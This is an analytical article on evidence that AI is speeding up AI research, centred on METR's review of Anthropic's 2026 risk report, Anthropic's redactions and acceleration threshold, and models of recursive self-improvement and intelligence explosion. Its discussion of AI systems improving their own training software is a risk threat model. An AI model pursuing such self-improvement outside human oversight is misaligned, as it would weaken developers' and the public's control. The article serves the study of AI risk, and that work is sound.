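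The staff themselves report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treats this as very weak evidence, with good reason, since the programmers in its early-2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) later judged that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but could not say by how much. It had cut the pay in its follow-up study from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

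Even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *a* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f / a)

If AI makes the tasks it helps with 12 times faster (*a* = 12), the work as a whole goes twice as fast when those tasks make up about 55% of it (*f* = 0.55). Even infinitely fast AI would raise the total speed-up only to 2.2, because the other 45% of the work would take as long as before. If AI instead helped with 90% of the work, still making it 12 times faster, the total speed-up would be 5.7. Widening the range of tasks AI can help with would therefore speed up the work more than making AI faster at the tasks it already does.

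Other estimates from 2026 differ widely. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up engineering 1.6-fold but overall AI progress only about 1.15-fold, which is what the formula gives if engineering limits about a third of the work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is also a large one, because code is now so easy to produce that people may merge changes they would not previously have bothered to write.

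#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the same reason and also cited commercial sensitivity. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

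The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful, because they could show whether Anthropic's methods were improving at roughly the threefold rate estimated by Ho and colleagues or the much slower rate estimated by Patel and Han. Without them, readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague reviewed that person's contributions.

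#### Whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In August 2026, the company publicly said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

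METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought that it had been passed, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

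On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. The announcement is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it does not independently confirm METR's estimate of what has happened so far.

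### When progress speeds itself up

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the modern version of this idea, AI systems improve the software that trains and runs AI. The better software makes the systems better at research or lets more of them run, and they then improve the software again, without waiting for new chips.

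Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency takes *k* times as much research as the last one, because the easy improvements have gone. Suppose also that each doubling makes research go *s* times as fast. If the latest doubling took a time Tₙ, the next will take

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ × k / s

If *s* is larger than *k*, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, software improves at a steady exponential rate, and if *k* is larger, each doubling takes longer. In the table, the first doubling takes eight months, the doubling time Ho and colleagues found.

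| k / s | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.25 | 5 years | 22 years |

If *k* stayed at 0.8, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 40 months, which is impossible. Software must eventually approach the best its hardware allows, and *k* will then rise sharply. The dispute is about how much progress would happen before then.

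Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled this for Forethought in 2025, assuming that AI had taken over all AI research. They described the difficulty of further progress by *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Their range for *r* ran from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If twice as efficient software means twice as much research, then

k / s = 2^(1/r) / 2

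which is 0.89 for an *r* of 1.2. Progress would then accelerate, though gradually at first. At 3.6 the ratio is 0.61, and progress would accelerate very quickly. At 0.4 it is 2.8, and progress would soon fade. Davidson and Houlden gave a probability of about 60% that such a process would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten.

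#### Harder ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this kind of growth would last, partly because good ideas become harder to find. His best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

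About 21 doublings took place over that period, so each needed about 1.15 times as much research as the last (*k* = 18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15). That is enough to make progress fade if the number of researchers stays the same. But if each doubling had also made research twice as fast, *k/s* would have been about 0.57, and chip development would have accelerated dramatically. Thorstad therefore needs to show that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's research capacity, which nobody has measured well for AI software.

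His stronger argument is that large increases in computing often bring only modest gains in performance. Zheng and colleagues' game-playing agents, for example, gained a fixed number of rating points from each tenfold increase in computation. If AI's research skill grows this slowly, most of the increase in research will have to come from running more copies, which may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results.

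#### Chips for experiments

A million AI researchers would still need computers to test their ideas. If experiments had to wait for chips, so that each doubling of software sped up research only 1.5-fold, the Forethought model's middle value of *r* would give a ratio of about 1.19 instead of 0.89. A fairly modest shortage of chips could thus make progress slow down instead of speeding up.

Better software can relieve the shortage by letting the same chips run more experiments, but only if small experiments are good enough. They may not always be, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether research labour can replace computation. They found that it easily could when they counted all the computation available for research. But the two were complements when they counted how many experiments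 a company could run at the scale of its largest models, which means that extra researchers without extra chips would add little. It is unclear from the data which measure is right.

In practice, the supply of chips would not stay fixed, because AI companies can spend rising revenue on more of them. This creates a slower feedback loop through the wider economy. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth could have sped up even if no single company's growth did. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Whether the trend continues depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing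 as fast at a much larger size.

#### What the measured speed-up says about the dispute

METR saw no sign that chips, experiments, data or a lack of new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more details. Forethought had reached a similar conclusion about data shortages, though tasks with slow outside feedback could still lag far behind.

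Thezvi takes METR's findings to mean that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. McCandlish notes METR's view that development could accelerate further by default. But the evidence so far covers about one doubling of the pace at one company. Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing throughout, even if no faster than before, so the result does not show what would happen if software improved on fixed hardware.

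The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 also shows that a single change of speed is hard to interpret. METR's comparison uses the following 18 months or so as a period of steady growth, which suggests a one-time increase in speed rather than the start of a self-reinforcing process. The current acceleration could also be a one-time increase if AI has already taken over most of the work it can easily speed up. In a self-reinforcing process, the pace would keep rising from one generation of models to the next without a matching rise in the growth of computation.
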